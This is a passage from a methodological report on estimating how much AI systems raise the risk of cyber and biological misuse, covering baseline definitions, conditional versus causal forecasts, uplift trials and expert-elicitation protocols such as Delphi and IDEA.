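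No statement can remove every ambiguity, and experts may not read a very long one. In a 2016 article, *Does water kill?*, Hernán proposed adding detail until experts in the subject agree that no meaningful vagueness remains. By that standard, the statement about the 50 programmers needs to mention their nationality only if the experts think it would change the number of successes. Experts' clarifying questions are a good guide to what is missing.

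### Access and use

Releasing a system gives people access to it, but some of them won't use it. The 40% in the running example is the chance for an actor who does. Suppose a quarter of actors adopt the new system and the rest stay at the present average of 26%. The population average is then

0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 26% = 29.5%.

The release has raised the average success rate by 3.5 percentage points, although each adopter has gained 14. With 100 attempts a year and $1 million of damage per success, the release adds $3.5 million of damage a year, compared with $14 million if every actor adopted.

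This calculation assumes that adoption is unrelated to the tools people use now. It probably isn't, because people who already use AI are more likely to try a new system. If all the adopters came from the half who use existing AI, each would gain only 8 points and the average would rise by 2. If they all came from the half who use none, each would gain 20 points and the average would rise by 5. The team therefore has to specify which people adopt the system as well as how many.

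People who never open the system may benefit too, because an adopter could use it to write attack software and sell that software to them. If this raised the chance for everyone else from 26% to 28%, the average would be 31%, a rise of 5 points instead of 3.5. Experts asked only about "users" would leave out the extra 1.5 points.

The difference between access and use also matters in trials. Active Site assigned people to groups with or without access to LLMs, so comparing the groups gives the effect of access. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed all three tasks, slightly fewer than in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant. If some participants with access had barely used the LLMs, the comparison would have understated their effect on people who rely on them. A team that uses trial results in a risk model should check whether the model requires the effect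 of access or of use. It should avoid multiplying an access effect by an adoption rate, since that would count non-use twice.

### "If it exists" and "because it exists"

Experts make a conditional forecast when they answer "If a model this capable exists in 2027, how many attempts will succeed?", but they estimate a causal effect when they answer the similar-sounding "If the developer releases this model on 1 January 2027, how many more attempts will succeed because of it?" In a conditional forecast, experts should treat the model's existence as evidence about other conditions that year. If such a model exists by 2027, AI has probably advanced quickly, so rivals are likely to have strong models too and defenders better tools.

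Suppose that in worlds where such a model exists, rival models are nearly as good, and attackers succeed 40% of the time with the model but would succeed 38% of the time without it. In worlds where no such model exists, they succeed 26% of the time. A forecaster who compares the two kinds of world will report a rise of 14 points, although releasing the model adds only 2. If the worlds with the model also had better defences, that would bias the comparison the other way, because attacks would be harder there.

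Statisticians write the conditional forecast as P(success | model exists) and the causal quantity as P(success | do(release model)), where "do" means that someone causes the event while everything leading up to it stays as it was. The notation comes from Judea Pearl. Jackson and colleagues describe his "do-calculus" as a mathematical framework for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions.

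Insurers planning for 2027 may want the conditional forecast, because they will face whatever actually happens. A developer deciding on a release needs the causal effect. To ask for it, the team should name an action and a date, and tell experts that everything before that date is the same in both worlds. It also has to decide which later reactions count. Suppose attackers succeed 26% of the time without the release. With the new system, they would succeed 40% of the time if defences stayed the same, but 35% if companies responded to the release by improving their defences. The effect of the release is then 9 percentage points with the response and 14 without it. The statement about the 50 programmers holds defences fixed, so it gives the 14-point effect.

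### A conditional forecast of biological risk

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, calls it the largest of expert views on how LLMs might enable the use of biological weapons. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

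According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary memo, participants predicted the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then predicted how that risk would change under 13 scenarios for what LLMs could do and several for safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting experiments. Several other capabilities produced similar increases, and the generalists' results were similar.

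It is tempting to read this as an uplift of 1.2 percentage points, or a ratio of 5. But the baseline is not a world without AI, or even a world without that capability. The institute labels it "unconditionally" in one of its charts, meaning that it fixed the outcome and the year but left AI progress, safeguards and government policy open. An expert making an unconditional forecast has to average over every future that could happen, including those in which AI passes the test. If *c* is the chance that it does, and *p* is the risk if it doesn't, then for a single consistent forecaster with the median figures,

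0.3% = *c* × 1.5% + (1 − *c*) × *p*.

With *c* at 10%, *p* is about 0.17%, and the ratio between the worlds with and without the capability is 9 rather than 5. The group medians need not satisfy this equation exactly, because each median may come from a different person. The correction may also have been small for many experts, since most didn't expect the capability until after 2030.

The gap between the conditional and unconditional forecasts is (1 − *c*) times the gap between forecasts for worlds with and without the capability, where *c* is the probability the forecaster gives to the capability existing. The first gap therefore shrinks as the capability becomes more likely, however dangerous the capability is. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. A forecaster who knew this would set *c* to 1,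 so the two forecasts would be identical and the apparent uplift would be zero.

The date in the condition is also ambiguous. In the memo, a caption describes the forecasts as the risk if "certain evaluation results were achieved in the first quarter of 2026". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a blog post about the same study, the caption for the same chart reads "the evaluation were performed" in that quarter. If AI first achieves the result in early 2026, attackers have had no earlier chance to use the capability. But if someone only runs the test then, the capability could be a year old, and both attackers and defenders may have had time to adapt.

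The experts also had to estimate the risk of an epidemic from a model's test score. They couldn't tell from the score whether the model was public, whether its safeguards worked or how many people would misuse it, so experts who agreed about the score could still imagine very different amounts of access and use.

A later survey suggests how much a conditional forecast can depend on the world in which experts imagine the condition being met. After o3 had matched the virologists, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, far below the 1.5% that the earlier experts had forecast if AI reached that level. The panels differed in make-up, so the comparison is imperfect, but one plausible explanation for the gap is that people who expected the result after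 2030 took it as a sign of a world transformed by AI, whereas it actually arrived in a fairly ordinary year.

Parry and colleagues also explain that "human-caused" covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. If the 2025 study used the term the same way, some of its 0.3% reflects accidents rather than misuse.

To estimate the effect of safeguards, the experts started from a different condition, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was then 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and the law required companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Taken at face value, these measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the AI capability had added.

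However, screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI. If it cut the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, the AI capability would still add 0.2 points after the safeguards, twice what a comparison with the original 0.3% suggests. The forecast is also conditional, and in a world where major economies have passed such a law, governments may take biosecurity more seriously in other ways, or may have just had a bad scare. To isolate the effect of the AI safeguards, the team would have to ask about two worlds with the same screening law and the same AI capability that differ only in what the AI companies do.

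### Two worlds that both have AI

An expert study can compare two carefully labelled worlds without estimating uplift. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons in between. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three rounds covering 24 kinds of AI risk, and rated the severity of the risks within their expertise.

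The experts considered two scenarios for the next five years. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new AI-specific mitigations. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". For cyberattacks and weapons, the experts' mean estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, was 21% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations.

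Both worlds have the same AI, so the 9-point difference is an estimate of what mitigation would achieve. MIT's *Severity & Concern*, a web page of interactive charts from the study, could mislead someone looking for an uplift figure because it labels the two scenarios "baseline" and "mitigated".

The 21% isn't the amount that AI adds either. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as people using AI to develop weapons or cause mass harm, and some of those people might have caused a catastrophe with older tools. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe on this scale is 15% in a world without AI and 25% in a world with it, and most catastrophes in the second world involve attackers using AI. The chance of a catastrophe involving AI could then be 21%, while AI adds only 10 percentage points to the total.

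Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they worried that a more specific version, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear even to them. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies, which would add noise to the comparison. The concern about anchoring is a fair argument against giving a spending figure, but a weaker one against naming the policies. The Forecasting Research Institute named particular safeguards in its scenarios, which gave experts something definite to picture without a budget.

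The Delphi team had more trouble with a question about risks to the welfare of AI systems. Its severity scale had no category for harm to an AI. When experts said who was responsible for addressing the risk, they also disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to humans. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts.

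## Putting numbers on the baseline

A baseline statement describes a world, but someone still has to put a number on it. In the example of the 50 programmers, the expert could answer 26 only because the example supplied every rate. Real teams take their figures from records of past attacks or control groups in experiments, or from further expert judgement where neither exists. Any error in the baseline figure carries over into the uplift estimate.

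### Records of past attacks

Murray and colleagues took most of the baseline figures for SaferAI's nine cyber models from historical rates. They drew on the security press, government cybersecurity agencies, police forces, and security vendors and consultancies. Where no overall rate existed, they generalised from individual cases.

Many of the statistics were two to three years old, and the team says they predate attackers' wide adoption of AI. The team points to GPT-4o's low score on Cybench and notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 5% of BountyBench tasks as late as February 2025.

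Some attackers may still have used AI, and how much this matters depends on the share of attempts that involved it. In the running example, actors succeed 20% of the time with no AI and 32% with existing AI. If AI users made 5% of the recorded attempts, the recorded success rate would be 20.6%, which is close enough to the no-AI rate. At 25% of attempts, it would be 23%. A small number of early adopters could account for a large share of attempts, since the most active criminal groups have the most to gain from new tools.

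Old figures also miss changes unrelated to AI. Murray and colleagues concede that data more than a year old may not reflect the current situation. They give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that was known for both encrypting and stealing victims' data but now increasingly just steals it. An analyst who uses older data to exclude more of AI's effects therefore also excludes more of these other changes.

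A more basic problem is that the records are incomplete and skewed. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can only report attacks they notice. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts and succeed in 20. If the records include 12 of the successes and 24 of the 80 failures, the apparent success rate is 12 out of 36, or 33%, although the true rate is 20%.

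Sources may also count different things as an attempt. A criminal who sends 1,000 phishing emails and breaks into two companies has a success rate of 0.2% per email, but 100% per campaign. Murray and colleagues faced this problem when they modeled criminals who break into networks and sell the access. They treated preparing a campaign as certain to succeed and applied the success rate to attacks on single targets. Anyone using a published rate has to check what it counts as an attempt before multiplying it by a number of attempts.

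### What expert review can catch

One cybersecurity expert reviewed each of the nine baseline models in full, and the team typically accepted the expert's suggested changes. Murray and colleagues ran a small experiment to see whether a reviewer would catch bad numbers. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, rewrote the reasoning to match, and sent the model to a reviewer, who objected to all three.

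| Step in the attack | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attacker's code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risk. The reviewer caught all three false values, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than it may seem. They had warned him that the model might contain intentionally false values, so he was presumably looking harder than usual. They also published only his comments on the falsified steps, and the result is less impressive if he criticised many of the other nine. A reviewer who criticised three of the 12 steps at random would catch all the false ones once in 220 tries, while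 one who criticised nine at random would do so 38% of the time.

The falsifications were also large, from 20 to 65 percentage points. Ordinary mistakes are often smaller, and the experiment doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice a figure that was 10 points too high.

The reasoning for the first step shows that the data only loosely constrained the estimate. The same statistic, that 6% of a security company's alerts concerned suspicious scripts, appears in the original argument for 50% and in the falsified argument for 85%. The team gave the original estimate a range of 20% to 90%, which includes the false figure. Both versions also included a warning that the source material was weak. If a team gives its experts the 50% without the range and the warning, the baseline will look much more certain than it is.

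Murray and colleagues worry that a reviewer who receives a finished model will anchor on its numbers. The reviewer in the experiment may have done so. When shown 85%, he suggested 60%, but he might have accepted the original 50% without comment. The team proposes having several experts build models separately and then work towards a consensus, which would cost more. A cheaper option would be to ask each reviewer for an estimate before revealing the team's.

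### A control group in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can count failures as well as successes, and they know what tools the participants had. The largest public trial of this kind in biology is the Active Site trial, whose results the forecasters in the previous section tried to predict. Earlier public studies, including those by RAND and OpenAI in 2024, mostly tested how well people could plan on paper and find information.

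*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports 76 participants in the internet-only group and 77 in the LLM group. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know which group each participant was in.

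The completion rates given earlier, 6.6% with the internet only and 5.2% with LLMs, represent only five and four people, so the difference between them is weak evidence about whether LLMs help. Hong and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks after seeing the results. They estimated that LLM access multiplies the chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest reduction and more than a doubling. The LLM group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

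The 6.6% is the trial's most useful number for setting a baseline, but it rests on only five people succeeding, and a standard 95% confidence interval around it runs from about 3% to 14%. It is still much better than the researchers' earlier estimate. Like the forecasters, they had expected too much, and planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the LLM group would succeed. Because the real baseline was so much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But 55.3% of the internet-only group successfully grew cells, far more than the researchers had expected.

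The 6.6% is not a novice's chance of carrying out a biological attack, or even of completing a whole laboratory project. The researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require participants to join the steps into one project. A risk model would need separate estimates for everything the trial left out. But participants also couldn't study the tasks outside their sessions or ask anyone for help, and the trial ended after eight weeks, so a determined person with a year might do better.

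### Control groups at a computer

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial for cyberattacks, which RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants of different skill levels attempted hacking challenges, half with AI tools and half without. On the easiest of three multi-stage attacks, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimates for completing a whole attack were not statistically significant.

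Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. When both groups score close to zero, a trial can't distinguish a useless tool from one that helps people most of the way but not to the end. Aguirre and colleagues found the strongest uplift for novices on the first questions in each challenge, which a count of completed attacks would not show. A team that needs a baseline for a hard task should record how far the control group gets as well as whether it finishes.

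A third experiment found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without LLMs, while 47 people with technical backgrounds worked under one condition only. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and over 17% with them.

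Zhang and colleagues summarise this as novices being "4.16× more accurate" with LLMs, but their confidence interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Starting from 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, which is about 3.6 times the baseline. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies would be larger with a higher baseline. From 40%, the same odds ratio would give 73%, which is less than double.

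One result from this study shows how much a control group's materials matter. On a long virology problem, the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper. The internet-only group scored 0.58 and the LLM group 0.53, which the researchers regard as statistically similar. They suggest that participants now had to interpret the literature rather than search for it. Mistakes in the instructions and refusals by some models also affected this task, so access to the paper may not fully explain the result. If it does, much of the LLMs' advantage in such work comes from finding the right source, and an actor who already has that source would gain far less.

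The same study compared the novices with experts who had no LLMs. Novices using LLMs outscored the experts on three of four tests. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks in the study. The result therefore shows only that the novices outscored experts who were short of time.

### What the control groups could use

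All three trials compared people with and without AI, but "without AI" involved different restrictions.

| Trial | What the control group could use | AI summaries in search results |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Search engines, videos, online textbooks and databases; could read forums but not post | Blocked on devices and the network |
| Aguirre and colleagues | No AI tools | Not specified in RAND's summary |
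| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary web search and other sources | Avoided by using Google's "Web" tab |

People may still use AI when it is blocked. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the Active Site control group admitted to occasionally using it for study assistance. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues tracked all use of LLMs on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. They considered cheating unlikely because most people doing the written tasks worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers.

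If a share *c* of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the treatment group, then

measured uplift = (1 − *c*) × true uplift.

If the true uplift is 20 points and 10% of the control group cheats by using AI, a trial would measure an uplift of 18 points on average. In the Active Site trial, the four control participants who admitted using AI made up about 5% of their group, so even if they had used it as freely as the LLM group, the bias would have been small compared with the statistical uncertainty. This assumes that everyone in the control group who used AI admitted it.

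AI summaries in search results work differently because they reach nearly everyone in an unrestricted control group. Suppose they raise that group's chance of success from 20% to 23%. A trial that leaves them on will then measure an uplift of 17 points instead of 20. A trial should block the summaries if it is meant to measure the total effect of AI, but leave them on if it is meant to measure what a chatbot adds to the internet as people now find it. In the second case, blocking them would give the control group worse tools than any ordinary user has.

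Participants' knowledge of which group they are in can also distort a baseline. Zhang and colleagues point out that no placebo exists for a chatbot, so people in a control group know they don't have one. In the Active Site trial, the control group's belief that LLMs would have helped them grew between the second and eighth weeks. People who feel deprived may try less hard, which would make the baseline too low. Hong and colleagues found similar levels of effort and frustration in the two groups, so this probably wasn't a large problem in their trial.

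### Baselines at or near zero

Some attacks have never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who rely on other people's software, attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The baseline numbers of such actors and attempts would both be zero. An uplift multiplier can't represent an increase from zero, because zero times any finite number is still zero. Experts would instead have to directly estimate the number of attacks with AI, which Murray and colleagues describe as a different challenge from estimating a relative change.

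Before accepting a zero, a team should ask whether it means "impossible" or just "not yet seen". If attacks occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*λn*). Setting this to 5% gives

*λ* = ln 20 ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After twenty years without an attack, the underlying rate could still be up to about 0.15 a year, or one attack every seven years, at the usual 95% confidence level. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk. The bound holds only for the conditions of those years and does not apply to a future in which many more people could attempt an attack.

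Tiny baselines cause almost as much trouble as zeros. Suppose two experts agree that an attack would have a 1% chance of success with AI, but one puts the chance without AI at 0.1% and the other at 0.01%. Their ratios are 10 and 100, but their differences are nearly the same, at 0.90 and 0.99 percentage points. For rare events, it is usually safer to ask for the chance with and without AI and report the difference, adding a ratio only if experts can defend the baseline to within about a factor of two.

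Rare but very costly attacks create a similar problem for estimates of damage. Suppose 99% of attacks cost $100,000 each and 1% cost $100 million. The average is about $1.1 million, of which $1 million comes from the rare attacks. A record of 50 attacks has a 61% chance of including none of the rare ones, and an analyst using such a record would estimate the average at $100,000, one-eleventh of the true figure. In the SaferAI models, experts gave ranges for the average damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to allow for extreme cases when giving such ranges, and recommend modelling the extremes separately. They also suggest that decision-makers may prefer an estimate of the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount to an estimate of the average.

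A new kind of attack is even harder to put a number on, because nobody can write a baseline for a scenario that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover such cases. Assessors who work from known scenarios therefore leave out part of what AI might add, and should say so next to the total.

### When nobody can observe a world without AI

For cybercrime, researchers can no longer collect new data on a world without AI. In November 2025, Anthropic described what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI, and Murray and colleagues cite it as a sign that AI is already increasing cyber risk. Crime statistics from 2026 onwards will therefore combine crimes committed with and without AI.

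In principle, an analyst can work backwards from the mixture. If a share *s* of attempts involve AI and succeed at a rate *p*ₐ, the rate without AI is

*p*₀ = (observed rate − *s* × *p*ₐ) ÷ (1 − *s*).

With an observed rate of 26%, half of attempts using AI and a 32% success rate for those attempts, this gives a baseline of 20%. If the analyst instead assumes that a quarter of attempts use AI, the baseline becomes 24%. Criminals don't report which tools they used, so *s* and *p*ₐ are both guesses, and the calculation gets less stable as *s* approaches 1. It also assumes that, without AI, the attackers who used it would have done no better than the others.

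Trials can still create a group without AI, but even this is getting harder. Paskov and colleagues note that AI tools are now so common in everyday work that researchers struggle to define a control condition and keep AI out of it. People who have relied on chatbots for years may also be worse at searching and reading without them than people were in 2021, so a control group recruited in 2027 would show the effect of losing AI rather than of never having had it.

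Figures for people *with* AI go out of date much faster. In the RAND trial, participants used AI models from around August 2025 as chatbots for up to eight hours, and almost never completed the harder attacks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs, using models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the researchers intervened only to deal with stalled programs.

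If a team assessing a new model in May 2026 had used the RAND trial as its baseline for "existing AI", it would have put the chance of completing a hard attack near zero and credited the new model with an ability that anyone could already get from Claude Code. The control group's results would have remained much more accurate, because people without AI had not suddenly become more capable.

In the retest, the researchers operated the agent themselves, so they didn't measure how many novices would manage to install it and persist with it. There were also no defenders trying to stop the attack, and Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may be helping defenders too. The retest shows that the old figure for AI-assisted attackers is too low, but it doesn't provide a new one for attacks on real companies.

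### Dating the baseline

A baseline figure needs at least two dates, one for the period the data cover and one for the tools the actors had. The publication date is a poor substitute, since Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 but collected their data in the summer of 2025. The tools also changed near the end of their eight-week trial, when the LLM group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Anyone using that group as a baseline for "existing AI" would need to list the models and when each became available. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed "versioned snapshots" as one remedy for the problems that changing systems cause.

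To report uplift against both a fixed and a moving baseline, a team has to keep one version frozen and update another. It should never overwrite the frozen number. If it finds a mistake, it should publish the correction under a new label, so that readers can tell it from a change in the world.

Keeping the baseline number fixed is different from keeping its definition fixed. Suppose a team finds from records for 2021 to 2023 that actors without AI succeed 20% of the time. By 2027, companies' improved defences have lowered every success rate by 3 percentage points.

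| Baseline in 2027 | Chance of success | Uplift if actors reach 37% with a new system |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen number: no AI, defences of 2021–2023 | 20% | 17 points |
| Frozen definition: no AI, defences of 2027 | 17% | 20 points |
| Current: half use existing AI, defences of 2027 | 23% | 14 points |

The first comparison combines AI's contribution with the effect of better defences, so it measures how much more dangerous the world has become. The second isolates AI's contribution. But the 17% can't come from crime records, since attackers in 2027 use AI. The team would have to run a trial in which people without AI face up-to-date defences, or ask experts how much the defences have reduced the old rate. It should label the 17% as an estimate, even if the original 20% came from data.

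The current baseline should change when the available tools change, which may not match an annual review. Only about eight months passed between the chatbots in the RAND trial and the agents in the retest. A team could keep a fixed set of test tasks and run each major new system on them, as Sperisen and colleagues did for less than $20. If the score rose sharply, the team would ask experts for a new baseline. If the systems solve every task, as they did in April 2026, the team needs harder tasks to measure further improvement.

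## Asking experts about the baseline and the uplift

After a team has written down a baseline, and perhaps put a figure on it, it still has to decide what to show its experts, what to ask them, and in what order. The experts might see the team's figure before or after giving their own. They might estimate outcomes both with and without the added AI, or only the difference. Published protocols for expert elicitation settle some of these choices, but the four main ones all predate the debate over AI uplift, so a team has to adapt whichever it picks.

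### Delphi, Cooke and SHELF

The MIT study used Delphi, a multi-round method. In its classical version, experts interact only by seeing a summary of the group's answers after each round. The answers are supposed to converge, but Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, found no established definition of consensus. Studies have defined it as anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement.

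Experts can converge on an estimate even when they have read the baseline differently. Suppose half the panel takes "without the new system" to mean no AI and answers 20%, while the other half takes it to mean existing AI and answers 32%. Everyone sees the average of 26% and moves towards it. The panel then seems to agree on an estimate for the present mixture of AI users and non-users, which no member had in mind. Sharing written reasons makes this less likely. Soares and colleagues describe a study of advanced melanoma in which three experts saw one another's anonymised estimates and reasons before revising their own. The researchers averaged the answers after two rounds instead of waiting for agreement.

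Cooke's classical model also tests experts with "seed" questions, whose answers only the team knows, and gives those who do better more weight in the final estimate. In a study of antibiotic resistance, the ten seed questions were about resistance rates in past years. For AI misuse, a team could ask about unpublished results from a trial's control group. That would test how well experts know what people achieve without an AI system, but not how well they know how much a system would help. Cooke's model doesn't require experts to talk to one another, so the briefing beforehand is the main chance to settle what the baseline means.

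The Sheffield elicitation framework, or SHELF, involves much more conversation. A facilitator first helps each expert make an individual estimate. The experts then meet, preferably in person, and the facilitator explores their differences and tries to bring them to a consensus. If they don't readily agree, they consider how a rational, impartial observer would sum up their views.

SHELF is probably better than Delphi or Cooke's model at catching a misread baseline, because a facilitator who hears two people describing different attackers can stop and clear up the confusion. But *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), which works through a SHELF case study, warns that junior experts may defer to senior ones and that seeking consensus can make a group overconfident. If the most senior person has the wrong baseline in mind, the others may adopt it.

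### IDEA step by step

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts give private estimates before and after a discussion. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues trace the protocol to Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Researchers later tested the whole procedure in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency started in 2011.

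Preparation takes two weeks to four months. The team drafts the questions, has at least two specialists review them, and recruits about 10 to 20 experts. It then holds an inception meeting to explain the procedure and, if time permits, go through the wording of the questions. After that, the experts may consult anyone except one another until the first round ends.

*Investigate.* Each expert looks into the questions and answers them privately. For a quantity, such as the number of successes in 100 attempts, the answer has four parts:

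1. the lowest plausible value;
2. the highest plausible value;
3. a best guess;
4. the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within the range.

The extremes come first because an expert who starts with a best guess tends to anchor on it, giving later answers that are too close to it. Starting with the extremes also makes the expert think about why the value might be unusually low or high. The word "plausible" discourages useless ranges such as 0 to 100. For the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues drop the confidence question, because people struggle to say how confident they are in a degree of belief.

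Experts can choose their own confidence level instead of all being asked for a 95% range, because people don't use fixed levels very precisely. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* reports an exercise in which people on a training course imagined driving a customer to Heathrow Airport, a journey of 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but the result suggests that "95%" meant little more to them than "very likely".

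The analyst then puts everyone's range on the same scale. With a best guess *B*, lowest value *L*, highest value *U*, stated confidence *C* and standard level *S*, the new limits are

lower = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S* ÷ *C*

upper = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S* ÷ *C*.

An expert who expects 26 successes and is 70% confident that the number will be between 15 and 40 gets an 80% range of about 13 to 42. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which this procedure reduced overconfidence.

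*Discuss.* The experts see a graph of all the answers, labeled with code names. The facilitator picks contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The purpose is to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and nobody has to agree.

In an example from Hemming and colleagues, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the outlier raised the average to 10.16. After a discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

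*Estimate and aggregate.* The experts answer again in private, and the analyst pools the second-round answers mathematically.

IDEA suits uplift questions well because finding and fixing differences in interpretation is part of the method. But a facilitator who looks for contrasting numbers won't notice when two experts give the same number under different assumptions. To catch this, the team has to ask each expert for their assumptions as well as their estimate.

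### Supplying the baseline or asking for it

Murray and colleagues use IDEA in their cyber work, but they set the baseline themselves beforehand rather than asking the experts to estimate it. They give the panel base rates, incident reports and similar past cases along with the questions about AI. Hemming and colleagues instead recommend withholding background data until the discussion after the first round, because experts may anchor even on irrelevant figures in it.

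The case for giving experts a baseline figure is strongest when good data exist. They can then spend their time on what nobody has measured, and all their uplift estimates start from the same baseline. *Using Expert Elicitation to Adjust Published Intervention Effects* describes a similar approach in health research, in which clinicians reviewed evidence on differences in care, patients and study design, then adjusted effects from published studies for their own health service. The case is weaker for cyberattacks, where a single figure can hide how incomplete the records are.

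A number can also influence people's estimates without persuading them. In another exercise in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, participants gave the probability that the 2011 census of England and Wales recorded more than 8 million Muslims, and the probability that it recorded more than 2 million. A random half saw the 8 million question first, and nobody saw the second question before answering the first. Each group had about 90 people, and those who started with 8 million gave higher average probabilities on both questions. The pattern held in each of the ten courses where the researcher ran the exercise, apart from one reversal in one course.

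The participants had no reason to treat the figure of 8 million as informative. A figure supplied by the team running a study carries more authority, so it may well have a stronger effect. But the participants were answering questions about a census and weren't specialists in the subject. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on cybersecurity or biosecurity experts estimating AI misuse.

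Supplying a number also creates a problem for experts who disagree with it. Suppose an expert believes that the 50 programmers in the running example would succeed in 40% of attempts now and 52% with the new system. If the team tells the expert to assume 26%, the expert could reasonably respond in three ways.

| What the expert keeps fixed | Chance reported with the new system | Uplift from the supplied 26% |
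|---|---|---|
| The level with the system, 52% | 52% | 26 points |
| The gain of 12 points | 38% | 12 points |
| The ratio of 1.3 | 34% | 8 points |

The same beliefs can therefore produce an uplift from 8 to 26 percentage points, and the team cannot tell which method the expert used. If the team had asked for a baseline first, it would at least have known that the expert rejected the 26-point figure.

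Adding a baseline question would increase the number of estimates by only about a fifth, because Murray and colleagues' method already asks experts for estimates at about five levels of AI capability for each risk factor. The panel would also need time to debate the baseline. The usual objection to asking is the time it takes, since experts who know both AI and the attack are scarce, and Murray and colleagues say that a single risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work.

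A reasonable compromise is to ask experts for the baseline first and reveal the team's figure during the discussion. If most experts say 40% and the team's records show 26%, either the experts or the records are missing something. If the team still wants a common starting point for its risk model, it can ask experts to suppose that the baseline is 26% and explain what would have to be true about the attackers or their targets for that to be right. An expert who has thought about why the baseline would be lower can better judge whether the gain from AI would be smaller too.

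### Levels, differences and ratios

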